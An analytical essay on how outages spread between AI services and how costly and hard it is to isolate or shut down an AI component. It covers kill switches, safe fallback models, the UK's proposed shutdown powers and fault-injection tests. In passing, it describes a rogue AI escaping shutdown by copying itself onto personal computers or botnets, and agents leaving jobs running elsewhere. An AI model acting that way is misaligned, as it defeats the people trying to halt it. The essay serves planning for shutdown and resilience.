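The start times of Claude and Grok offer a sharper test. In the illustration, each of Claude's 20 incidents has a 14-minute window centered on its start, and together the windows cover 4.7 hours of the quarter. If Grok's 20 incidents start at random, the expected number that land in a window is 0.04, or 0.13 if all incidents happen in the busiest third. A match by coincidence is therefore fairly unlikely, and the contract between the companies makes a link more believable than timing alone would.

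The same reasoning applies to records of many outages. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between different providers, but their counts leave some room for doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of days, so by chance it would have had one on about three of the 29 days when Claude did, but it had one on seven. If outages fall evenly across the week, the probability of seven or more shared days is about 4%. If they all fall on weekdays, the number expected by chance rises to 4.5, and the probability of seven or more rises to about 15%. Busy weekdays might therefore explain the excess, without any halt spreading from one company to the other.

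Chu and colleagues note that Anthropic and Character.AI both rely on Google's cloud. A dependency graph would show Google as a shared supplier, yet Claude and Character.AI had no outage days in common. Chance alone would have produced about two, so finding none is weak evidence against coupling through Google. A shared supplier can cause outages at both customers only when a part they both use fails.

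A common pressure can also produce a cluster of outages without any single common fault. In November 2026, nine organisations, including Microsoft, Anthropic, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency, had outages within six days. Wall Street executives and the agency told Congress that the outages were related to work on fixing security flaws. *Incidents in the news*, a roundup on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, found explicit reports of such work only for the agency's own outage. A new router was the suspected trigger of a US air-traffic stoppage, and Workday's backup site had mistakenly written to its live databases. If many firms were hurrying to patch their software that month, every r in the formula would have risen at once, and overlaps would have become more common even without one outage causing another.

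### What one misread incident does to λ

In the invented record that gave λ = 0.5, other halts caused four of the eight halts, three of them in the largest incident. Suppose a later investigation finds that one faulty update stopped all four services in that incident, and that they went down at different times only because the update reached them at different times. The three halts that seemed to be caused become starting halts, which leaves one caused halt in the whole record:

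λ = 1/8 = 0.125

The expected total from one starting halt, 1/(1 − λ), falls from 2 to about 1.14. The update still stopped four services, so they were no safer than before, but the remedy is different. Installing the update on one service at a time would have helped a lot, while fallbacks would have done little good if the update had reached them too.

If a share m of the halts recorded as caused by other halts actually had a shared cause, correcting the record lowers λ to λ(1 − m). Here m is three quarters. Correcting the opposite mistake, where a caused halt was recorded as independent, raises λ. If one of the two single-halt incidents had caused the other, the original record would have five caused halts out of eight and a λ of 0.625.

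Including the shared cause in the graph raises λ again. If the four services had stopped because a cloud region failed, rather than because of an update, the record would have nine halts, five of them caused by other halts, and λ would be 0.56.

The morning of 3 September gives a similar spread with real services. The table counts ChatGPT as one halt and leaves Gemini out:

| What happened | λ without Memphis as a node | λ with Memphis as a node |
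|---|---|---|
| Memphis stopped only Grok | 0/3 = 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Memphis stopped Grok and Claude | 0/3 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| It stopped both, and their users then overloaded ChatGPT | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

SpaceXAI's statement supports the link from Memphis to Grok, so with Memphis in the graph the morning's λ is at least 0.25. The rest of the range comes from what the companies have not disclosed. An analyst with many incidents like this should calculate λ twice, counting every doubtful halt first as a starting halt and then as a caused one, and publish both figures. Choosing the more likely explanation for each incident would give a single number but hide how much of it was guesswork.

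### Two outages with a published sequence

OpenAI's accounts of two outages in July 2026 show how much more an analyst can do with a causal sequence. On 23 July, a company that supplies OpenAI's infrastructure was carrying out routine network maintenance. OpenAI (2026) describes these steps, in Pacific time:

1. At 07:44, the supplier's maintenance system extended the work to network devices it was not meant to touch, and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region.
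2. Requests between OpenAI's services and the things they depended on failed or timed out. This disrupted ChatGPT, the developer platform, the coding tool Codex and features that handle files.
3. At 08:49, OpenAI's engineers began to move traffic away from the region. The supplier reversed the change and restored the region's connections by about 11:26.
4. The supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, then switched on in further regions and dropped legitimate traffic.
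5. Engineers got the defences lifted where they mattered most, and everything recovered by about 14:26.

With the supplier's network as a node, the first wave consists of five halts, four of them caused, so its λ is 0.8. The second wave is harder to count because OpenAI does not say why the defences switched on, which services the wave hit, or when it began. The defences may have misclassified the returning traffic as an attack, in which case the second wave was part of the same cascade. Although the account is careful, its times do not quite fit together. The summary puts the initial recovery at 11:16, ten minutes before the time it gives for the restored connections.

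The outage of 25 July started inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration update changed some routing in a way that was incompatible with the running version of an internal service. That service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the developer platform and Codex from about 01:59 to 02:50. Engineers reversed the update and tried to block it, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working. An automatic deployment then reinstalled the update, causing a second disruption from 04:24 to 04:58.

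According to OpenAI, the same fault occurred twice in one night and took down three products each time. A status page would show only when the products failed, which would leave open the possibility that the first failure created a backlog that caused the second, as happened at AWS. Given OpenAI's explanation, each disruption has its own starting halt, in the internal service, and three caused halts. Six of the eight halts were therefore caused by another halt, so λ is 6/8, or 0.75. Dobson and colleagues' one-hour rule for power lines would also separate the two disruptions, because the gap between them was 94 minutes.

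An analyst who mapped only OpenAI's products and left out the internal service would get a λ of zero for the same night. A published λ therefore means little without the list of nodes used to calculate it.

The 16 July 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) gives the period of errors as 11:30 to 15:15 and notes that most came in the first hour. It doesn't give a cause or the order in which the models failed, so an analyst can record that a halt happened but not how it spread.

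### What a write-up has to disclose

To estimate λ from published accounts, an analyst needs the following for each incident:

- When each service stopped and recovered, measured from its error rate and not from the first status update, with the error rate that counts as a halt.
- What stopped each service: the loss of a named supplier, a fault that hit it directly, extra load, or an engineer's decision to switch it off.
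- Which internal services failed, and not only which products.
- Which outside supplier was involved, and which of that supplier's other customers were affected. SpaceXAI's "compute partners" are the missing entry for 3 September.
- Whether a second wave came from the first or from a new fault, and which services it hit.
- How much traffic arrived from users of other services that were down.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. A supplier may be unable to name its customers, but each customer can say whether that supplier's failure caused its own outage, as Perplexity and DataRobot did after the AWS outage.

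Estimating λ also requires accounts of small incidents, which lists of major outages like AWS's leave out. Suppose the operators in the invented record write up only the two incidents with more than one halt. Those contain six halts, four of them caused by other halts, so λ comes out at 0.67 instead of 0.5. The bias could be considerable in real data if the 6% of incidents with a postmortem are mostly the large ones. A one-line entry for every incident that stopped only one service would correct it, and would take the company little work to publish.

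## Estimating how hard one AI component is to isolate

Deliberately isolating a component can be hard for two separate reasons. Engineers have to find and shut down every connection and copy through which it could keep working, and the people who relied on it have to manage without it. A component may present only one of these difficulties. An experimental agent that nobody depends on may have jobs running under a dozen accounts, while a login service may have a single off switch that managers would be afraid to use because so many people depend on the service.

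### Closing every connection

The simplest way to estimate how hard a component is to isolate is to count its boundary edges, the links between it and everything outside it. In the network of eight services, model M has three boundary edges, to the translation tool T, the tutoring service U and the router R. The login service L has two, to U and the support desk S. Closing all of a component's boundary edges isolates it completely.

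Dependency arrows show only what needs M, but to isolate a component, engineers also have to cut its access to whatever it can act on. For an agent that can send email and edit a customer database, they need a second graph, with arrows from the agent to everything its tools and credentials let it change. A dependency graph would probably omit these links, because the database works without the agent.

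To protect only one target, it is enough to find a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal leaves no route from the component to that target. Suppose an agent can reach a payments database through its billing tool, its script runner or its ticket system. The first two go through the same gateway, while the ticket system connects to the database directly. The agent has three boundary edges, but closing two links (from the gateway to the database and from the ticket system to the database) protects the database. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that have no link in common, which here is also two.

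The cut with the fewest links may not be the cheapest. If the gateway also carries the rest of the company's payments, closing its link to the database might cost $100 an hour, while closing all three of the agent's own links costs $3. Closing three links is then far better than closing two. An analyst can account for this by weighting each link by the hourly loss from closing it and finding the cut with the lowest total weight.

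Gaps in the map matter more for closing connections than for estimating losses, because one overlooked link to a minor customer hardly changes the loss estimate but could leave a dangerous component connected. If engineers have an independent 99% chance of finding each link, they have a 97% chance of finding all of them when there are three, but only a 5% chance when there are 300.

### Copies, regions and shared buildings

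Many AI services run in several places at once. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for the financial technology industry, describes how, when one data centre goes offline, traffic may move to another region, copies of the software may restart elsewhere, and queued tasks may still run. An agent may also have started jobs or passed instructions to other services, and these continue after its model has stopped. Firms pay for most of these features because they help a service survive accidents. Extra copies of M make it harder to switch off. They differ in this from substitutes for M, which reduce the disruption caused by losing it.

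According to the article, operators who need to isolate a model should be able to revoke credentials, suspend access to the developer interface, disable the model's endpoints, block its tools, freeze task queues and lock sensitive data. Each step needs someone with the authority to take it, who may work at a different company.

Isolating a component at a lower layer means fewer things to close, but it affects more of the other services. Shutting down a whole data centre, for example, takes one order to one operator. A-Team Insight warns that trading systems, settlement and compliance archives may share the same infrastructure, so the order could halt services unrelated to the emergency.

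In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding them all could be effectively impossible. For that case, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics across a wide area. Either would halt nearly every service in the area, including those people would need to recover.

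It is easier to keep the boundary small from the start. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, recommend that developers consider every action a tool would allow and grant only the permissions a task requires. They compare scenarios of lost control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Fewer permissions should reduce both, since an agent without a cloud account has one less place to leave a running job. Barnett and colleagues also propose identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, which would make it harder for a rogue system to gain new connections.

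### Descendants and dominators

For the second difficulty, the analyst needs to know which services would lose something. M has five descendants (T, U, R, S and the captioning site V), but if the rival model N can take over R's requests, fewer than five would lose something.

A stricter test is whether a supplier dominates a service, meaning that every route to the service passes through that supplier. To apply the test, we add an imaginary source that feeds M, N and L, the three services with no supplier of their own. Every route from the source to T or V passes through M, so M dominates both. M doesn't dominate R, which can also be reached through N, or U, which can also be reached through L, even though U cannot run on a login service alone.

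Descendants treat every supplier as essential, while dominators treat any one supplier as sufficient. As long as nothing overloads and each service needs at least one of its suppliers, the number of services that really halt lies between the two counts. The table below also gives the cost of a four-hour isolation during which N copes with any extra load:

| Component isolated | Boundary edges on the map | Services it dominates | Other services that halt | Descendants | Cost over four hours |
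|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 280 |
| L | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 280 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| R | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 120 |
| T | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 |

R has three boundary edges if both of its models count, and two if engineers leave its unused connection to N off the map. Halting L loses as much value as halting M, even though L has fewer descendants, because L's two dependents are the most valuable. Halting N stops nothing else on the map but still loses 200, because N has customers outside the map.

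Dominators are most useful for exposing a fallback that isn't independent. For example, if M and N run in the same cloud region, that region dominates R.

### Calculating the cost

The isolation cost adds up the losses of every affected service in every hour:

isolation cost = sum of (hourly value × share lost)

Suppose S is worth 30 an hour to its users, T 20, U 40, V 10, and N's other customers get 50 an hour from N. M, L and R have no separate values here, because people benefit from them only through the other services. For the same reason, T's 20 must leave out whatever V's users gain from it. Engineers isolate M for four hours:

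| What happens | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| N absorbs all of R's requests | (20 + 40 + 10) × 4 | 280 |
| N collapses under the extra load | (20 + 40 + 10 + 30 + 50) × 4 | 600 |
| R limits what it sends, so S runs at 75% | 280 + 30 × 0.25 × 4 | 310 |
| R limits what it sends, and human tutors restore half of U after an hour | 310 − 40 × 0.5 × 3 | 250 |

All four cases have the same dependency graph, yet the highest cost is more than twice the lowest. The difference comes from N's capacity, one setting in R, and whether any tutors are available.

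R's limit increases the total loss by 30 if N would have coped anyway, and reduces it by 290 if N would have collapsed. Without the limit, the expected total loss is 280 + 320p, where p is the probability that N collapses, so the limit is worthwhile for everyone together once p exceeds about 9%. If R's operator cares only about S, it chooses between a certain loss of 30 and a loss of 120 with probability p, so the limit is worthwhile for that operator only when p exceeds 25%. Between 9% and 25%, the operator would do better without the limit, at the expense of N's other customers.

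Setting hourly values is harder than doing the arithmetic. If T's users open another translation website, T's owner loses money but the users lose very little, so the analyst has to decide whose losses count. Harm to people is hard to measure in the same units as lost sales. A hospital's losses may also be small for the first ten minutes and severe after an hour, which the formula can handle only if the hourly value changes over time. It is probably best to report serious harms separately and use the sum for the rest.

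### When the ranking changes

The order of components ranked by isolation cost often changes. Suppose that S and U let signed-in users continue for an hour without L. Suppose also that the tutors reach their students through U's website, so they can replace M but not L. At night, U's hourly value falls to 5 and S's to 10, the tutors are asleep, and R sends so little traffic that N can absorb it. N's customers are spread around the world and need it equally at all hours.

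| Isolation | M | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour by day | 77.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 hours by day | 250 | 210 | 200 |
| 24 hours at daytime values | 1,400 | 1,610 | 1,200 |
| 4 hours at night | 140 | 45 | 200 |

Losing M does the most harm when the halt lasts one or four hours by day, losing L does the most over 24 hours, and losing N does the most at night. L overtakes M after a little over seven hours because the tutors keep reducing the harm from losing M, while nothing replaces L. If the tutors are exhausted after eight hours of work and stop, the harm from losing M for 24 hours rises to 1,700 and M ranks first again.

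The quality of a fallback matters as well as its capacity. If N resolves only 80% as many support questions as M did, S delivers 60% of its usual value instead of 75%, even though the router still records every request as answered. The four-hour loss from isolating M then rises from 250 to 268.

Human fallbacks get worse when people stop practising, even if nothing in the graph changes. A tutor who has spent two years checking M's explanations may be slow to write one from scratch. If the tutors need three hours to get started and restore only a quarter of U, they save 10 instead of 60, and the loss from isolating M is 300.

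Recovery dependencies can move a component to the top of the list on a particular day. Suppose T can run without L but needs it to restart. If a power cut has just shut everything down and ended all login sessions, four hours without L keeps S, T, U and V offline and costs 400. Restart times add to the cost in any case. If T takes two hours to come back after engineers reconnect M, those hours cost another 60.

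The loss from isolating two components together, like their reach, can exceed the sum of the separate figures. With no limit in R and no tutors, isolating M causes a loss of 280 and isolating N a loss of 200, but isolating both causes a loss of 600 because S has no model left. Someone who finds the same dangerous flaw in both models can't use a list of losses for single components to estimate the total.

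### Dependence as an obstacle

One common argument is that AI could become hard to unplug even if it doesn't resist. As more services rely on a system, switching it off damages more things that people value, which gives more people a reason to oppose the shutdown. Banks that governments consider too big to fail are in a similar position. The evidence of danger will probably be uncertain, while the losses from a shutdown are immediate and easy for those affected to identify. Some users may also be emotionally attached to a chatbot they talk to every day.

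Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into higher-stakes settings with broader permissions. Broader permissions would add connections that must be closed to isolate a component, and higher stakes would increase the loss from isolating it.

Suppose isolating M for four hours would prevent a harm of 60,000 that has probability p. On average, isolation is worthwhile if 60,000p exceeds its cost, so p must be above 1% when the cost is 600, but only above about 0.4% when it is 250. Good fallbacks lower this cost and so let decision-makers act on weaker evidence, which could matter a lot if the first signs of danger are ambiguous.

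There are good objections to the dependence argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegating work to AI does not by itself mean losing control, since people may keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is correct, but the other options have to exist in practice, and a firm can lose them without noticing. Competition between providers should also help, because a customer who can leave M for N is less dependent on M. This is probably right for one customer leaving on an ordinary day, but in an emergency many customers leave together, and N may not have room for them.

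The argument from dependence is mainly about the period before everyone agrees that a catastrophe is coming, when a shutdown looks harmful and may seem unnecessary. After that, society might accept almost any loss to prevent the catastrophe, as another objection claims.

### Falling back to a weaker, trusted model

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare for switching off a dangerous model by having a weaker but more trustworthy one ready to replace it. The closest precedent is the backup power supply that hospitals must have. The provider would do most of the work before any emergency:

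1. Sort its customers' uses by how long each can tolerate an interruption, and decide which need a replacement within seconds.
2. Choose a substitute for each use, which might be an older model, a narrow system or a procedure without AI.
3. Adapt the instructions that customers send to the main model so that they also work with the substitute, and test the switch.
4. In an emergency, notify customers and redirect their requests, while customers add human checks for the riskiest tasks.
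5. Restore the main model only after finding and fixing the fault.

In the running example, suppose M's provider can start an older model within 15 minutes, and that this model gives S, T, U and V 70% of the value they get from M. The four services are worth 100 an hour together, so they lose 25 in the first quarter of an hour and 112.5 in the rest of the four hours. The total, about 138, is less than half of the 310 lost when M is isolated, R limits its traffic and there are no tutors. N also receives no extra load, since R can keep sending requests to the same provider. The older model can presumably run on the servers M was using, so the provider need not keep many machines idle.

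However, the substitute may have the same fault. A trick that defeats M's safeguards could also work on an older model with similar training, so the danger would remain after the switch. A substitute from a different developer would be safer in this respect but would bring back the capacity problem. For the most critical tasks, a fallback without AI is the more cautious choice, even if it is much less capable.

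If the newest model that everyone trusts is several generations old, applications built for its successors may not work with it at all. Providers also retire old models, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they would need to keep some of them ready to run as safe fallbacks.

Safe fallback also can't recall copies that run outside the provider's control, such as a model whose weights anyone can download. If authorities had to shut down a data centre to stop those copies, it would still reduce the loss, as long as the fallback ran elsewhere. The proposal is at an early stage, and the cost of keeping substitutes ready is unclear. It seems most worthwhile where an interruption of minutes could hurt someone, and hard to justify for uses such as homework help.

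### Testing whether a substitute is real

A fallback plan is useful only if the substitute can do the work. Shelby, who classes AI dependencies by how easily a firm could replace them, also ranks them by how critical they are, and reserves the strictest treatment for those that are critical and irreplaceable. Three invented cases from a British financial firm show how this works:

- An AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and the firm still has a staffed contact centre that could take over. The dependency is critical but degradable. The main danger is that managers will cut the staff because the assistant works so well.
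- An AI model watches transactions, and the firm has scrapped the fixed rules that did this before. Nothing can replace the model, so the firm should plan an exit, perhaps by maintaining a set of rules again.
- One provider's model supports the assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. No single use may be critical, but the firm would lose them all at once.

The third case would be easy to miss in a business's register that lists each use separately, just as someone counting M's descendants one by one could fail to notice that they all depend on M.

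A firm has to pay for available, practiced staff to keep a fallback from becoming what Shelby calls fictional. This is a sensible test, although the classification is qualitative and the cases are illustrations rather than evidence from real firms. As a next step, Shelby suggests scoring each component by the time and effort needed to replace it.

Isolation cost could supply part of that score. A fallback is worth the difference between the isolation cost without it and the cost with it. The tutors are worth 60 in a four-hour halt. If U's operator expects ten such halts a year, the tutors save 600, and if keeping them in practice costs 1,000, the operator has a financial reason to let them go. The calculation would change if it included a rare halt of several weeks, or the benefit to everyone else of being able to switch off M quickly. An operator that ignores both will tend to keep too few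 fallbacks, which is the main argument for making fallbacks compulsory. Failure drills can show whether the figures are realistic.

### The UK's proposed shutdown powers

British lawmakers have debated several powers to stop AI systems or remove suppliers, mostly as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a February 2026 committee debate, the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed letting ministers order regulated organisations to remove, disable or modify hardware and software for national security (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). In September, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) described late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology providers.

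The most detailed shutdown proposal came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who worked on it with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The proposal, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important networks have been compromised or disrupted, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

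The regulations would also have to set rules for data-centre operators, covering the equipment needed to carry out an order, secure communication with the minister, regular emergency exercises, and a review before a data centre could reopen. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the government intervened to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to vary or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation.

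Most of these provisions address the first difficulty, closing the system down. The exercises, for example, are meant to ensure that operators can receive an order safely and carry it out. The amendment does not explicitly require anyone to find out which other services would stop, or require those services to have fallbacks, though the regulations could add this. This gap is significant because shutting down a shared data centre could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, which is one of the harms that would justify an order. The option of targeting one AI system instead of the whole building would help, but only if the operator can isolate that system from the others.

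ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government opposed the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its reason was that people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related objection that switching off access would give little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

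Both objections concern copies and developers outside the country, not the losses a shutdown would cause. They are strong objections to the idea that Britain could protect itself from every dangerous model with a shutdown. If the model runs in a foreign data centre, closing British ones could cause those losses without isolating it. The objections are much weaker when an attack is running from servers in Britain, where a shutdown order might be the quickest way to stop it.

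Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower government amendment of 19 October, which aims to help officials understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. On 16 November, Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote on the bill was eight days away. Two days later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

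### How long replacement takes

Deliberate withdrawals are the best evidence of how quickly dependents can replace a supplier, but the dates that governments and companies publish are mostly deadlines. Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice before it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some customers may have switched in an afternoon, and others may have finished late and lost service, but we can't tell how many did either from the notice period alone.

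Government orders to drop a supplier have allowed very different amounts of time. In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to stop using security software from the Russian company Kaspersky. They had 30 days to find where they were using it, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it. In July 2020, the British government told telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, more than seven years later. Software is usually faster to replace than radio equipment on masts, so an AI model is probably closer to the Kaspersky case. However, US agencies were given a month just to find the software, and an agency could have more trouble finding an AI model hidden inside another supplier's product.

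Advance notice greatly reduces the cost of losing M. Suppose T's developers need 20 days to rebuild their tool around another model. With 60 days' notice, they can finish before M disappears, and neither T nor V loses any service. If M stops without warning, T and V together lose 30 an hour for the 480 hours of rebuilding, or 14,400 in total. That is more than 50 times the cost of the four-hour isolation with R's limit and the tutors. The developers' work costs the same in both cases.

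To make model withdrawals useful for prediction, a provider could record when each customer learned of the withdrawal decision, when it last used the old model, and when its requests to the replacement reached their normal volume. Customers would have to report how long they were without service and how much worse the replacement was. Providers already log requests to their own models, so most of this would require no new measurement when a customer moves between them.

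## Testing predictions by making components fail on purpose

Analysts can't choose when outages and retirements happen, and published accounts often leave out the details they most need. With fault injection, which engineers also call chaos engineering, an engineer makes a component fail on purpose and compares the services that halt with a prediction. The engineer can simply stop a program, but O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering*, a guide that draws on experience at Netflix, also lists running code that imitates input and output errors and keeping a search system's processors fully busy.

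### One drill, step by step

Suppose the operators of the invented network of eight services want to know what model M's halt would do. A drill could go like this:

1. Write down which services should halt, how soon and for how long, and date the note. Here the prediction is that the translation tool T, the tutoring service U and the captioning site V halt, and that the router R switches to M's rival, N.
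2. Limit the possible damage. Start on a test copy, then use a small share of live requests at a quiet hour, and set an error level at which the drill ends automatically.
3. Stop M and change nothing else.
4. Record every service's error rate on one clock, starting before the stop. Include services that should be unaffected, because those are where surprises appear.
5. Restore M and keep recording until every service works and every queue is empty.
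6. Find the reason for each wrong prediction, correct the graph, and test it on a different component.

The support desk S needs R. If S also halts, R may have failed to call N, N may have rejected the extra requests, or R's password for N may have expired. Each cause needs a different fix, so the operators need R's logs as well as a list of what stopped.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend the same approach for teams of AI agents, testing them in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm.

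### Killing 30% of a social network

Researchers have also used fault injection to test how well a dependency graph predicts failures in general. In *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025) ran such a test on a research application that resembles a small Twitter. It has several databases and 12 services, including the gateway that receives users' requests. Each service runs in a container, a package that engineers can start or kill separately. They built the dependency graph from request traces.

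In the live test, a script killed a random 30% of the containers and left them dead while a load generator sent about 300 requests a second. The requests loaded home timelines, viewed other users' timelines and published posts. Server errors and broken connections counted as failures. Every service had one container in half of the 32 runs, while five services had three replicas (identical copies) each in the other half.

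The simulation drew 4.5 million random sets of dead containers per run. A request succeeded if the gateway and every service listed for that request type had a live replica and a path of live services connected them. The overall success rate weighted home timelines at 0.6, user timelines at 0.3 and posts at 0.1.

Without replicas, the simulation predicted a success rate of 0.161 and the live test gave 0.186. With replicas, both figures were 0.305.

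Krasnovsky and Zorkin had hypothesised that the error would be at most 15% of the predicted value. The first result slightly exceeds this limit, at 15.6% (0.0251/0.1610). Their reported average error of 13.5% matches the result of dividing by the observed value instead.

A major revision, Krasnovsky's *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025), has a single author and covers five kill rates. Krasnovsky (2026), in conference slides for *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, gives these success rates:

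| Containers killed | Predicted, no replicas | Observed, no replicas | Predicted, replicas | Observed, replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4182 | 0.5533 | 0.6281 | 0.6969 |
| 30% | 0.1613 | 0.1775 | 0.3054 | 0.3054 |
| 50% | 0.0454 | 0.0376 | 0.1145 | 0.0958 |
| 70% | 0.0014 | 0.0067 | 0.0132 | 0.0155 |
| 90% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

At 30% without replicas, the error is now 10% of the prediction, which is within the original limit. The exact match with replicas is weaker evidence for the prediction than it looks. The prediction was too low at 10% and too high at 50%, so the predicted and measured curves had to cross somewhere in between, and they happened to cross near 30%.

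The slides also report a correlation of 0.992 between predictions and results, but almost any formula in which success falls as more containers die would correlate strongly with the results. For example, (1 − p)⁴, where p is the share of containers killed, ignores both the graph and the replicas, yet its correlation with the same ten results is about 0.98.

### Why the match was close

The traced graph seems to have contributed almost nothing to these predictions. At 30% without replicas, four of 12 containers die, and there are 495 ways to choose them. A home timeline needs four particular services, counting the gateway, so it loads only if all four victims are among the other eight, which happens in 70 of the 495 cases. A user timeline needs three services and loads in 126 cases. A post needs at least nine, which leaves at most three that could safely die, so posting always fails. The weighted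 average is:

0.6 × 70/495 + 0.3 × 126/495 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.161

The same counting reproduces all ten predictions in the table to within 0.0002, if the number of victims is rounded up and every post needs all 12 services. It uses the kill rate, the number of replicas, the weights and the lists of needed services, but not the arrows. Krasnovsky and Zorkin wrote those lists by hand. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone who knows what each request needs can predict roughly how often it will fail, but much weaker evidence that a program could learn those needs from traces.

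Two other features of the design helped. The load was light enough that the surviving containers never ran short of capacity, so nothing failed through overload. The script also killed containers at random, as the simulation assumed, but real failures often come in groups. Suppose the 12 services ran on three machines, four to a machine, and one machine failed. A third of the containers would fail, but a home timeline would load two times in three if its four services shared a machine, and never if they were spread across all three. The random-kill calculation gives a 14% chance of loading in either case.

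The results of the live runs were also suspiciously similar. Under the simulation's rules, any single set of four kills leaves a success rate of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, yet the 16 runs without replicas had a standard deviation of only 0.0013. Independent runs would each need to average about 40,000 random sets to agree so closely. Krasnovsky and Zorkin used a fixed random seed, so the runs probably repeated the same kills, and all 16 may provide little more evidence than one run would.

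It is also unclear whether the live test ever killed the gateway. The paper describes the gateway as "generally kept alive" in that test, while the simulation could kill it. Protecting it in the simulation would raise the predictions to 0.242 without replicas and 0.448 with them. The observed rate with replicas was only 0.305, so the live script presumably did kill the gateway at times. An analyst who followed the paper's description instead of the script would have concluded that the model failed.

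This design could not have reproduced most of what made the outages in earlier sections so long or so widespread. The killed containers stayed down, so the test included neither recovery nor a backlog, which together accounted for most of AWS's October 2025 event. Because the system had spare capacity, the kills caused no load shift or retry storm. Predicting when a service is vulnerable to overload that outlasts its cause takes far more than a graph; Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing models, simulators and imitation services to do it. Random kills also leave out shared causes, such as one faulty update to several services, and wrong answers, since each container is either running or dead. Krasnovsky and Maslovskaya (2026), in *Stochastic Connectivity as the Foundation of a Runtime Model for Microservice Availability*, list correlated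 failures, missing traces and failures that change over time among the limits of the approach.

### A second application and a missing need

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, repeated the test on a demonstration online shop with 16 services, running 5,000 trials at each of five kill rates. Each one-minute trial killed a random group of services, waited 15 seconds and then sent 100 requests. With 10% of services killed, the model predicted a success rate of 0.781, but the measured rate was 0.683. With 90% killed, it predicted 0.050, and the measured rate was 0.172. The model was too optimistic when few services were down, whereas on the social network it was too pessimistic at 10%, so no single correction would fit both applications.

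Counting from the hand-written lists reproduces these five predictions as well. Treating background messages as optional made practically no difference in the study because none of the listed services depended on those messages, so the lists determined this result before any container failed.

The list for product recommendations was probably incomplete. It named only the recommendation service, but in a later experiment on the same shop, Krasnovsky (2026, *Procrustes-Bering-Sheaft*) found that recommendations also failed when the product catalogue stopped. If this was already true in 2025, adding the catalogue to the list lowers the prediction at 10% from 0.781 to 0.750, which closes about a third of the gap.

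The later experiment shows a subtler mistake, which is to assume that a request will succeed as long as some path to each needed service exists. The shop's front end gets suggestions from the recommendation service, which consults the catalogue. The front end then calls the catalogue itself to fetch the products. Krasnovsky tested six states: everything healthy, each of two services stopped, and each of three connections cut. A rule that checked only for paths was wrong in two of the six. When the front end lost its direct connection to the catalogue, a path remained through the recommendation service, so the rule predicted success, but the request failed because the front end had to make that call itself. The rule made the same mistake when the recommendation service lost its connection to the catalogue. Checking for each required call instead gave the right answer in all six states, although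 the test covered only one type of request, sent twice in each state.

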